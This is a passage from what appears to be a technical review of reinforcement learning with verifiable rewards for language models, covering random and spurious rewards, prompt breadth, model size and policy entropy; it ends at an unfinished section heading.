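Clay and colleagues present these results as a counterexample to Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RLVR mainly makes a model's existing correct answers more frequent. Yue and colleagues compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On MinervaMath, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

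Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that its trained version could solve. They also measured how well the base model predicted each token of trained models' answers, and found that it was already likely to write those answers. They made this second measurement on only two problems.

Lucky guesses are a problem for this method, because random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the AIME problems that the base model rarely solved. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. The pattern was similar in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

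They found that distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, works differently. A distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model at every number of attempts they tried. Its training data contained solutions that the base model might never have written.

The AIME experiment is consistent with this argument. A model that succeeds 3.92% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so the base model could already solve the problem at pass@128. The quotation about Qwen3 1.7B is also consistent with it, since that model's pass@1,024 was about 99%. Where the model had no measured successes, dense rewards failed too. Clay and colleagues also report that the model combined partial steps into valid solutions unlike the one they used for fine-tuning, but that comparison doesn't show whether the base model could have written them.

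The experiment is also narrow. The researchers trained and tested on the same problem, so a model that had only learned to write 117 would get full marks. Their dense reward contained most of the solution, including the most common wrong answer, so writing such a reward requires already knowing how to solve the problem. Still, the experiment shows that partial credit can turn a rare success into a reliable one in a run where exact checking barely helped.

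### The evidence from 2026

Many newer results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang divided each gain into finishing before the token limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the earlier model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems lost in training, this last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved. After more sampling and a reading of the solutions, only five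 still looked like new successes.

In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, Yang also used hints, a teacher's solutions and other aids to supply the physical set-up the model lacked on problems it almost never solved. None of these aids clearly beat ordinary training on new problems, and the success rate on a problem rose only after the model had sampled a success on it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the strongest reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They accept that base models outperform trained models when given many attempts, but dispute what this means. If a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, its estimated success rate is 1/8 and its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on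 other problems. Overall pass@256 could therefore fall even if training produced real gains.

Their training run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, the average score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, and fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256 attempts. During the run, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable.

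They then trained only on problems with no correct rollout, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from groups of rollouts that are all wrong, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's mean. This makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifts probability to the model's other possible outputs. The model can learn this way without a single success, but the result still depends on how much probability the prior gives to better answers.

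These gains are modest. Their final method, which gives most weight to unsolved problems, raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more questions. It raised pass@256 by less than half a point on MATH-500 and MinervaMath, and did not raise it on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. A model may also still be able to solve a problem it has failed 256 times, since with a true success rate of 0.1% it would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise treats large-k pass rates as a useful but imperfect measure of what a base model can do.

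A low pass@k after training can also understate what a model can do. Zhou and Li (2026) found in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* that trained models no longer start certain kinds of solution but can still complete them. Supplying only the opening of a neglected approach raised the completion rate from 1.8% to 21.2% in one set-up.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently. It would complete all ten about once in 170,000 attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@k test to detect. If training raised each step to 90%, the model would succeed 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts the ability to combine such steps as new. Someone looking at the separate steps could equally say that training only made existing skills more reliable.

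Studies of models' internal workings have not settled whether RLVR creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the model's internal representation of arithmetic errors. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that RLVR makes models select correct answers more reliably where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the base model's ability. That is a fair reading of the evidence if "new" includes combinations of familiar steps.

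### From a coin toss to a perfect checker

Most real rewards are less informative than the step-by-step one and more informative than a coin. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of such imperfect rewards and describes a simple measure of their quality. A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a refusal to reward a correct one. If the checker makes these errors at random, then on average

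$$J=1-\text{false-positive rate}-\text{false-negative rate}$$

is the difference between what a correct answer earns and what a wrong one earns. Subtracting the group's mean removes everything else, so J gives the strength of the signal that reaches the model. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

| Reward | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0% | 0% | 1 |
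| A rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| A language-model judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Perfect checker with 40% of its verdicts reversed | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Perfect checker with every verdict reversed | 100% | 100% | −1 |

A reward decided by a biased coin also has a J of zero. If the coin rewards 70% of answers, the false-positive rate is 70% and the false-negative rate is 30%.

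In theory, a lower J slows learning without changing its direction, as long as J stays above zero. In one experiment the review covers, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5 7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors. With half the questions reversed, it did not learn. The 4.8% starting score is far below the 64.6% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for this model, so much of the rise probably came from better formatting. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with only 30% of questions reversed, although J was still 0.4, so the theory does not cover every model.

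J also does not account for coverage. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, giving it a near-perfect J of 0.99. If the model answers correctly only 0.48% of the time, about two thirds of all rewards go to wrong answers. The average update still favours correct answers, but in a short run most of the rewarded answers are wrong. This may be one reason false positives tend to do more damage than false negatives at the same J. In a code-generation experiment with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when false positives dominated and 16.0 when false negatives did, compared with 20.8 for a clean reward.

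Reward errors are more dangerous when they follow a pattern the model can learn. The review describes arithmetic experiments in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar reward improved the Qwen2.5-Math models in Shao and colleagues' experiments, because those models solved more problems when they wrote code. This kind of reward makes the model produce the rewarded pattern more often, and whether that helps depends on what else the model tends to write with it.

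A coin-flip reward contains no trigger for the model to learn and doesn't help it find rare answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code more often under random rewards, but it already did so in 65% of its answers before training. The prior probability of the film quotation was less than a hundredth of that, which proved too low even with a correct reward.

J describes only rewards for complete answers, so it does not cover step-by-step rewards. Step-by-step rewards can distinguish between two wrong answers, so training needs less coverage. The model has to produce only some of the steps some of the time, rather than the whole solution. Reachability therefore depends on the information in the reward as well as on the starting model.

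The extra detail usually comes from a language model that judges each step, and its judgments can be wrong. In one study in the review, when researchers used such a model as the reward, the trained model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% while its reward kept rising. In another, rephrasing the answers removed 43% of the gain in reward, so the judge had been scoring wording as well as logic. Clay and colleagues avoided much of this risk by writing out the five steps for a single problem in advance, which is hard to do for thousands of training problems.

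## How training prompts and model size change the outcome

Training prompts determine what the model writes about. This could matter a lot when rewards are random, because the updates then change whatever the model happens to write. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards can help only when the prompts cover a narrow subject, and that a broad range of prompts makes the model worse at everything.

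### Maths questions and general chat

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo 3 on narrow and broad sets of prompts. They gave each rollout a random score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 instead of using a coin flip, but the advantages still average zero.

| Model | Narrow set | Broad set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 maths questions from DeepScaleR | 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT |
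| OLMo 3 | 100 maths questions | 10,000 prompts, split evenly between maths, code and following instructions |

Qwen's accuracy rose on both MATH and AMC when it was trained on the 100 maths questions. When it was trained on the chat prompts instead, its accuracy barely improved on MATH and fell on AMC. Clay and colleagues show these scores in a graph but don't give the exact numbers. AMC is a small test, so a drop of a few points could be noise.

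A simple explanation is that the model rarely writes maths when it replies to chat messages, so the random updates mostly affect other kinds of text and don't change how it solves problems. Mao and colleagues' runs on random tokens fit this explanation, since accuracy hardly changed unless the prompt included an instruction to solve a maths problem.

Clay and colleagues also report that Qwen's policy entropy stayed low with the maths questions but jumped at the first step with the chat prompts and stayed high. A single update should hardly change the model, so the jump may reflect the prompts rather than the training. Replies to open-ended messages vary more than solutions to maths problems. The chart they cite for this result shows only OLMo models, so the claim is hard to check.

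### The collapse of OLMo 3

The OLMo 3 experiment covered more skills. Clay and colleagues tested maths with GSM8K, general knowledge with MMLU, and instruction following with IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. They started from three versions of the model: one that had only been through pre-training and mid-training, one with supervised fine-tuning added, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown.

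All three versions were trained on the broad prompts, but only the fine-tuned version was also trained on the narrow ones, so it gives the most direct comparison of the two prompt sets.

| Test | Before training | After 400 steps on 100 maths questions | With 10,000 mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86% | about 32% | collapse near step 400 |
| MMLU | about 65% | about 62% | collapse near step 400 |
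| IFEval | about 79% | about 77% | collapse near step 400 |

Training on maths prompts alone ruined the model's maths score but left its other scores largely intact, while training on the mixed prompts ruined all three scores. These included MMLU, which tests general knowledge, even though that was not one of the three subjects in the mix.

To track the change, Clay and colleagues had the model answer 200 prompts in each of the three training subjects before reinforcement learning and saved the answers. Every 50 training steps, they measured the probability the current model assigned to these answers and its entropy at each token. Half of the prompts were also used in training.

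With the mixed prompts, the old answers became less probable and entropy rose by similar amounts in all three subjects. The change was just as large on prompts the model had never seen in training. In the fine-tuned version, entropy rose sharply at about step 400, when the test scores collapsed. With the maths questions, entropy fell slightly in all three subjects even as the GSM8K score dropped by more than 50 points.

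Entropy rose earliest in the pre-trained version and latest in the DPO version. Clay and colleagues had expected this, because each stage of training makes a model more certain of its outputs. Their reasoning fits the mathematics of the update, which gives likely tokens a weaker push. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets a tenth of the push that a token with a probability of 0.90 gets, so a more certain model should change more slowly under the same random rewards. But the three versions differ in more than certainty, so the experiment can't show that certainty caused the delay.

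### Sharpening on narrow prompts, erosion on broad ones

Clay and colleagues explain that a model trained on narrow prompts keeps giving its usual answers to similar questions, so those answers receive most of the chance rewards and become even more likely. Accuracy rises if the usual answers are right, as the researchers suppose they are for Qwen, and falls if they are wrong. On broad prompts, by their account, chance rewards encourage every kind of response to every kind of prompt, so the model gradually loses what it has learned. In the extreme case, it would assign about the same probability to every token.

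The sharpening account leaves out the random penalties, which cancel the random rewards on average. Shao and colleagues made this point about a similar explanation. Something else must push the model towards its usual answers, and it probably isn't clipping here. Clay and colleagues describe the OLMo runs as fully on-policy, so the current model generates every rollout it learns from and clipping has no effect.

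Repeating questions might push the model towards its prior. In a set of 100 questions, the model sees each one many times, so it has many chances to get stuck on a single answer. Once it is stuck, its rollouts are nearly identical and their updates cancel. That answer is most likely to be one that was common at the start. Clay and colleagues say that repetition drives the model towards its prior, but they don't describe this mechanism.

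Even so, sharpening is a poor explanation for OLMo 3's result. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned version answered 86% of GSM8K correctly, so its usual answer to most of these questions was right. Sharpening would make it give those answers more consistently, which should have kept the score near 86% or raised it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a much lower score, on a harder test, and improved. Clay and colleagues say the result depends on the base model's initial accuracy, but on these figures OLMo 3 was at least as likely to improve.

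The account could still be right if the 100 training questions were much harder than GSM8K, so that training reinforced mostly wrong solutions. The model might also have learned a habit, such as stopping early or leaving out the final answer, that makes it fail even when its reasoning is correct. A sample of its wrong answers would help show which happened, but Clay and colleagues report only the scores. Their result is good evidence that the damage stayed mostly within maths, but much weaker evidence that sharpening caused it.

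The erosion account is more plausible, although random rewards do not push a model towards giving all tokens equal probability. Earlier training has set the weights to make sensible text likely, and most random changes to those weights make it less likely. Enough noisy updates can therefore degrade a model even if the reward doesn't favour bad output. The speed of this decline should depend on the size and number of updates and on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its MATH accuracy after training on chat prompts, so broad prompts don't always erode every skill.

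The effect of spurious rewards depends on the model as well as the training prompts, so Clay and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it depends "entirely" on the prompts. In their experiments, training on 100 maths questions improved one model and badly damaged the other. Narrow prompts were also not enough to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B when Chen and colleagues trained it on past AIME problems, or when Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained it on generated arithmetic.

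These two failures are compatible with a weaker claim that Clay and colleagues also make, that narrow prompts and a strong prior in the subject are both necessary. But some results from Mao and colleagues count against the weaker claim too. When they kept the maths instruction but replaced the maths questions with general-knowledge ones, OLMo 2 ended with a higher average score than with the maths questions.

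Clay and colleagues, citing the developers' report, also treat OLMo 3 as a model that random rewards do not improve. That can't be true of every version, because Mao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the arithmetic score of one OLMo 3 7B checkpoint, taken late in mid-training, by almost 18 points. That checkpoint had not been fine-tuned, so both findings could be true of the models each group used.

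### Subject, number and repetition

The narrow and broad sets differ in three ways, and the experiment doesn't show which one matters. The subject changes from maths to a mixture or to general chat. The number of prompts rises from 100 to 10,000. And if each training step uses the same number of prompts, training repeats each narrow prompt 100 times as often as each broad one.

The original random-reward experiment helps separate the effects of these differences for Qwen. Clay and colleagues' narrow set shares only its source and subject with the set Shao and colleagues used, although Clay and colleagues describe the two as the same. Shao and colleagues drew 64 questions per step for 300 steps, or 19,200 in all. A set of 100 questions would have had to repeat 192 times to supply that many. Shao and colleagues' model still improved by 21.4 points, so Qwen doesn't need a small question set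 or heavy repetition to gain from random rewards.

Chat prompts most likely did not help because of their subject, since both groups used thousands of prompts and the model improved greatly with maths prompts but not with chat prompts. The comparison is rough because the groups used different kinds of random reward and may have differed in other settings.

A controlled test would train the same starting model separately on four sets of prompts for the same number of steps. Existing results cover only part of this comparison.

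| Subject | Number of prompts | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OLMo 3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 100 | gains (Clay and colleagues) | maths collapses (Clay and colleagues) |
| Maths | thousands | gains (Shao and colleagues) | not tested by either group |
| Mixed or chat | 100 | not tested by either group | not tested by either group |
| Mixed or chat | thousands | little change on MATH (Clay and colleagues) | all three tests collapse (Clay and colleagues) |

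The gaps matter most for OLMo 3. Its wider collapse might come from the mixture of subjects, or from training on 10,000 different prompts instead of 100. Training it on 10,000 maths questions would help separate the two. If only its maths got worse, the mixture of subjects would explain the wider collapse, but if everything got worse, the number of prompts would be the better explanation.

When runs have the same number of training steps, a smaller set of questions repeats more often. Separating the effect of set size from the effect of repetition therefore requires runs of different lengths. For example, researchers could compare three runs: 100 questions seen ten times each, 1,000 questions seen ten times each, and 1,000 questions seen once each.

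Training on other subjects would also help test whether the damage stays within the training subject. If it does, random rewards on 100 programming tasks should harm the model's code but not its maths. Each condition needs several seeds, as well as a matching run with correct rewards. If the model gets worse in that run too, the training settings are probably unsuitable.

To rule out leaked questions, the test should include new problems, such as those Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated. The maths training sets should also be equally difficult.

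### Smaller and larger versions of a model

Shao and colleagues suggest that smaller models benefit less from random rewards because they retain less knowledge from pre-training for the rewards to bring out. The two Qwen2.5-Math models are the best comparison because they share the same pre-training data.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score before training | 36.2% | 49.4% |
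| Answers with code before training | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| Score when forced to begin with Python | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Average gain from rewards that changed its strategy | 28.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Share of that gain from switching to code | 78.7% | 58.3% |
| Start of improvement with random rewards | after about 100 steps | within 50 steps |

The smaller model gained more than the larger one when forced to use Python, so it did not lack useful knowledge to bring out. It also gained more on average from the rewards that changed its strategy, although the two averages may not cover the same rewards. Its weakness was specific to random rewards, and Chen and colleagues also found that it gained less from these than the 7B model.

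The share of answers that contained code before training may explain some of this. If random updates make that share drift, the smaller model starts with closer to an even chance of drifting away from code. Rewards that depend on the answer can avoid this by favouring code directly. If this explanation is right, size would matter only through how often each model already wrote code.

Shao and colleagues trained four Llama models, with either 3 billion or 8 billion parameters, and found no clear gain from random rewards at either size. The two instruction-tuned models are useful to compare because they started with the same MATH-500 score. The larger one learned from correct rewards but did not clearly benefit from random ones. The two models come from different Llama releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

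### Different results at the same size

Models of the same size can respond very differently to random rewards. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or nothing from them, but the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers gained 11 points in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

The OLMo 2 checkpoints in the study by Mao and colleagues are a stricter test because they differ only in how much training they have had. Their average gain from random rewards ranged from almost nothing to 26.8 points, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints. At the checkpoint with the largest gain, most of the improvement came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. OLMo 3 7B is about the same size as OLMo 2 7B, but its large gains appeared later in mid-training.

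A larger model does not necessarily produce the target behaviour either. In the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues, Qwen3 8B never produced the target sentence and never learned it, while the smaller Qwen2 7B did both. Size did seem to affect how easily fine-tuning raised the prior. After the researchers fine-tuned all four models on film quotations, the probability of the target fell in order of size, from 42.8% in the largest model to 8.0% in the smallest. A larger model may therefore learn a behaviour more readily from its training data, but only if the data contain it.

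Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how a model responds to random rewards. Shao and colleagues also emphasize in their revised abstract that models differ greatly in whether they have habits that random rewards can usefully strengthen. A better test of size would compare how random rewards change models of different sizes that were trained on the same data and start at the same accuracy. The two Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on the same data but start at different accuracies.

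Evidence about large and recent models is missing. The random-reward experiments by Shao, Chen, Clay, Mao, Oertell, Yan and the two Wu groups include no model above 32 billion parameters and none released in 2026. The largest model, QwQ-32B, improved. Companies may have tried random rewards on larger models without publishing the results. Testing large or recent models would require harder questions than those in MATH-500, because a model that already solves nearly all of MATH-500 has little room to improve.

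## What policy entropy shows and does not show

When a fair coin flip decides each reward, the average reward stays near one half however the model changes, so the reward curve can't be used to track training. Policy entropy does change, and training software can compute it from the model's probabilities without knowing the correct answers. Researchers often interpret a fall in entropy as growing confidence or lost variety, and a rise as exploration. These interpretations may be right, but a model can become more confident or more varied without becoming more accurate.

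### Entropy per token and per answer

If a model chooses among options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of the choice is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

A 60/40 choice between two options has an entropy of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or 0.673. A 90/10 choice has an entropy of 0.325. The maximum for two options is 0.693, at 50/50, and the minimum is zero, when one option is certain.

A language model makes such a choice at every token, among many thousands of options. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) gives the usual per-token measure, which averages the entropy over the tokens of an answer y, and then over answers and questions x:

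$$\mathcal H_{\text{token}}=\mathbb E_{x,y}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The theory of Chen and colleagues uses the entropy of the whole answer instead:

$$\mathcal H_{\text{answer}}=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The entropy of whole answers equals the average sum of their token entropies, so it depends on length. An answer made up of ten separate 60/40 choices has an entropy of 6.73, or 0.673 per token. If the model adds ten tokens of fixed text, the answer's entropy is still 6.73, but the average per token halves. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) points out that training software usually logs the per-token average. Padding alone can therefore make the logged entropy fall.

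### Why random rewards change entropy

Cui and colleagues (2025) derived an approximation for the change in entropy after one update. Apart from a factor for the step size, it is

$$\mathcal H(\pi_{\text{new}})-\mathcal H(\pi_{\text{old}})\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x),\,A(x,y)\big)$$

The covariance is positive when likely answers tend to have high advantages. Suppose the likelier option in the 60/40 choice has an advantage of +1 and the other has −1.5, so the weighted average is zero. The covariance is then 0.6 × ln 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 × (−1.5), or about +0.24, and entropy falls. If the signs are reversed, entropy rises. If a coin flip decides the reward, both options have an expected advantage of zero, so the expected covariance is also zero. According to this formula, random rewards should leave entropy unchanged on average.

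Policy entropy changed steadily in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. They point out that the approximation in which random updates cancel ignores clipping and keeps only effects proportional to the step size. Effects proportional to the square of the step size can remain.

The two-choice example shows how. Suppose a random update is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds of the first option by 2.72. (Real updates are much smaller.)

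| Starting choice | Entropy before | Entropy if the odds rise | Entropy if the odds fall | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.673 | 0.496 (80/20) | 0.651 (36/64) | 0.574 |
| 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.166 (96/4) | 0.542 (77/23) | 0.354 |

The 60/40 choice is already close to maximum entropy, so its entropy can rise only a little but fall a lot. The entropy of the 90/10 choice can rise more than it can fall.

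Chen and colleagues prove a general version for training without clipping. With step size η and groups of G rollouts, the expected change is approximately

$$-\,\frac{1-2^{1-G}}{G}\,\Phi(\pi_{\text{old}})\,\eta^2$$

where Φ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p,

$$\Phi=1+(1-2p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Φ is +0.92 at a 60/40 split, so entropy should fall, and −0.76 at 90/10, so entropy should rise. Φ changes sign at p = 0.176 and p = 0.824, and entropy falls on average between these values and rises outside them. Chen and colleagues say this is consistent with the rising entropy in their unclipped runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because entropy would rise if the model's initial probabilities were skewed enough. The formula covers only one update, so it can't by itself predict the course of a whole run.

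For training with clipping, they prove only an upper bound on the change, which depends on how often clipping occurs and how far the clipped ratios exceed the limit. The example suggests why clipping might matter. In the update that raises the entropy of the 90/10 choice, the unlikely option rises from 10% to 23%. With a ratio limit of 0.2, a rewarded rollout stops pushing it up at 12%. Entropy fell in their clipped runs.

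Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with correct rewards instead and found that entropy fell even without clipping, though less than with the default limits. Before training, the model generally gave its correct answers higher probability than its wrong ones. Correct rewards therefore tend to favour likely answers, which lowers entropy under the covariance formula. When Jin and colleagues raised only the upper ratio limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy increased, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens that earned rewards could rise further.

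*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers another reason why reinforcement learning often makes models more confident. A model's internal representations of different texts are quite similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B (1 would mean that they all point in the same direction). Rewarding a token in one text therefore tends to make the same token more likely in others. This can help explain why entropy falls when most rewards are positive, but it is a poor explanation for any fall under coin-toss rewards in GRPO, where penalties cancel the rewards on average.

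### Accuracy when entropy rises or falls

Many of the unclipped runs by Chen and colleagues improved with random rewards while entropy rose, so lower entropy cannot have caused those gains. Entropy fell in the clipped runs, and some of those got worse. In one run on the harder AIME training problems, the model became very confident and settled on a poor policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that entropy has no fixed causal relationship with accuracy. They think concentrating probability helps when most of it is already on correct answers and otherwise reinforces mistakes.

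Jin and colleagues tested whether a model must give up entropy to gain accuracy from correct rewards. They measured the model's entropy on 1,000 training prompts before reinforcement learning. During training, they added a bonus for higher entropy whenever entropy fell below that level. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of an ordinary run, which had lost most of its entropy early and whose accuracy then levelled off.

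They also correlated entropy with test scores during training. The correlations run from −1 to +1, and a positive value means scores tended to be higher when entropy was higher.

| Test | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +0.42 | +0.13 |
| MATH-500 | +0.09 | +0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | +0.59 |
| MinervaMath | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
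| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.63 | −0.32 |

On three of the four maths tests, entropy was barely correlated with average accuracy but moderately correlated with pass@64. This makes sense, since a model with more varied answers is more likely to produce a correct one in 64 attempts. The correlations for programming and instruction following are strong but have opposite signs, so no single rule covers all the tests. Entropy and accuracy can also both change over a run for unrelated reasons, which makes even the strong correlations hard to interpret.

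Low entropy came with overconfidence. After ordinary GRPO training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up the loss of entropy, made the overconfidence worse.

### Rewarding confidence or agreement

Several groups have rewarded confidence directly, without using correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes three versions of entropy minimisation by Agarwal and colleagues (2025). One fine-tunes the model on its own outputs, another uses low entropy as the reward in reinforcement learning, and the third adjusts token probabilities as the model generates text, without changing its weights. All three rest on the idea that sharper probabilities can bring out useful abilities the model already has.

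*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards of this kind on a pre-trained Qwen3 1.7B model.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | What happened with long training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | a final answer that matches the most common one in the group | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities that are far from equal | slow decline |
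| Token-level entropy | low average entropy over the answer's tokens | repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | high average log-probability of the tokens written | repetitive text |
| Probability | high probability of the whole answer | very short answers |

The last three failures follow from the formulas. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each below one, so every extra token lowers it, which favors short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this length penalty, but the model can improve the average by repeating predictable text, much like the padding in the earlier example.

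*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from such rewards across several model families and tests. The largest gains are for the Qwen2.5-Math models, which scored at or near zero before this training because they often failed to follow the instructions. Chandak and colleagues criticised weak baselines of this kind, and much of the improvement may be in instruction following. However, models that already followed instructions also improved.

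### How agreement sharpens the prior

He and colleagues use majority voting to show what these rewards have in common. Suppose the most common answer to a question has a total probability p, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the model that produced the rollouts. If training continued until that round's objective reached its maximum, the new probability would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

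With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% probability would rise to 80%, then 92%, then 97% over three rounds. Real training is slower because each update is only partial. He et al. prove that the probability approaches 100% as long as the same answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely. In the theoretical limit, the final answer becomes certain, but the different solutions that lead to it keep their relative probabilities.

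Majority voting rewards the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. If a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10%, training on this reward would push its success rate on that question towards 100%. If the other 60% all goes to a single wrong answer, training would push the success rate towards zero. Entropy falls in both cases. Unlike a coin-toss reward, majority voting consistently favours one answer, but the model's prior determines which one.

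Training on individual questions fits this account. He et al. trained the Qwen3 model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They then checked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable token. On 22 problems, that answer stayed right or stayed wrong while the model's confidence in it increased. On two it changed from wrong to right, and on one from right to wrong.

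### Early gains and later collapse

On a collection of about 17,000 maths problems, He and colleagues found that majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat correct rewards on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later, the rollouts increasingly agreed with each other while accuracy fell. Entropy dropped faster throughout than it did with correct rewards. Someone watching only the entropy and the reward would have thought the run was still succeeding.

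Tuning postponed the collapse but didn't prevent it. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the size of the update batches, the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the number of rollouts. Nearly every setting led to a decline. Even when they combined the most stable choices, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

Training on fewer problems prevented collapse for at least 600 steps. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more failed. He and colleagues suggest that a small set makes the model overfit a few answers without changing its general behaviour. The run with 512 problems moved only about twice as far from the original model as the run with 32, which is modest support for this explanation. A small training set also does not protect a model from every uninformative reward, as OLMo 3's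 collapse in maths showed.

Another experiment trained the model on 32 problems chosen because its majority answers to them were wrong. After 100 steps, the rewarded majority answers were always wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. This resembles the gains from incorrect labels that Shao et al. found. He et al. argue that sharpening can carry over to other questions where the model's confident answers are more often correct. In a smaller test, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward rollout was usually wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems changed from wrong to right. These experiments don't rule out that better formatting or leaked test questions also contributed to the gains on the older exams.

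The starting model made a large difference. With majority voting, rewards for the pre-trained Qwen2.5 1.5B almost never matched the correct ones by step 200. For a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, more than 80% still matched at the end of training. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer. In both families, the model that failed sooner started with higher entropy. He and colleagues therefore see entropy as a consequence of sharpening and think it is not enough to predict which models will benefit.

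He et al. propose a better predictor, the *model collapse step*, which is the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match those from a correct checker. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that reached this step later also gained more from ordinary training with correct rewards. The test predicted these gains better than pass@k did, and used 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training. Applying the definition as written requires correct answers, because it compares the majority-vote rewards with correct ones, although He et al. say that the test needs none. Seven models from three families are also too few to show that it works in general.

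### Splitting entropy by correctness

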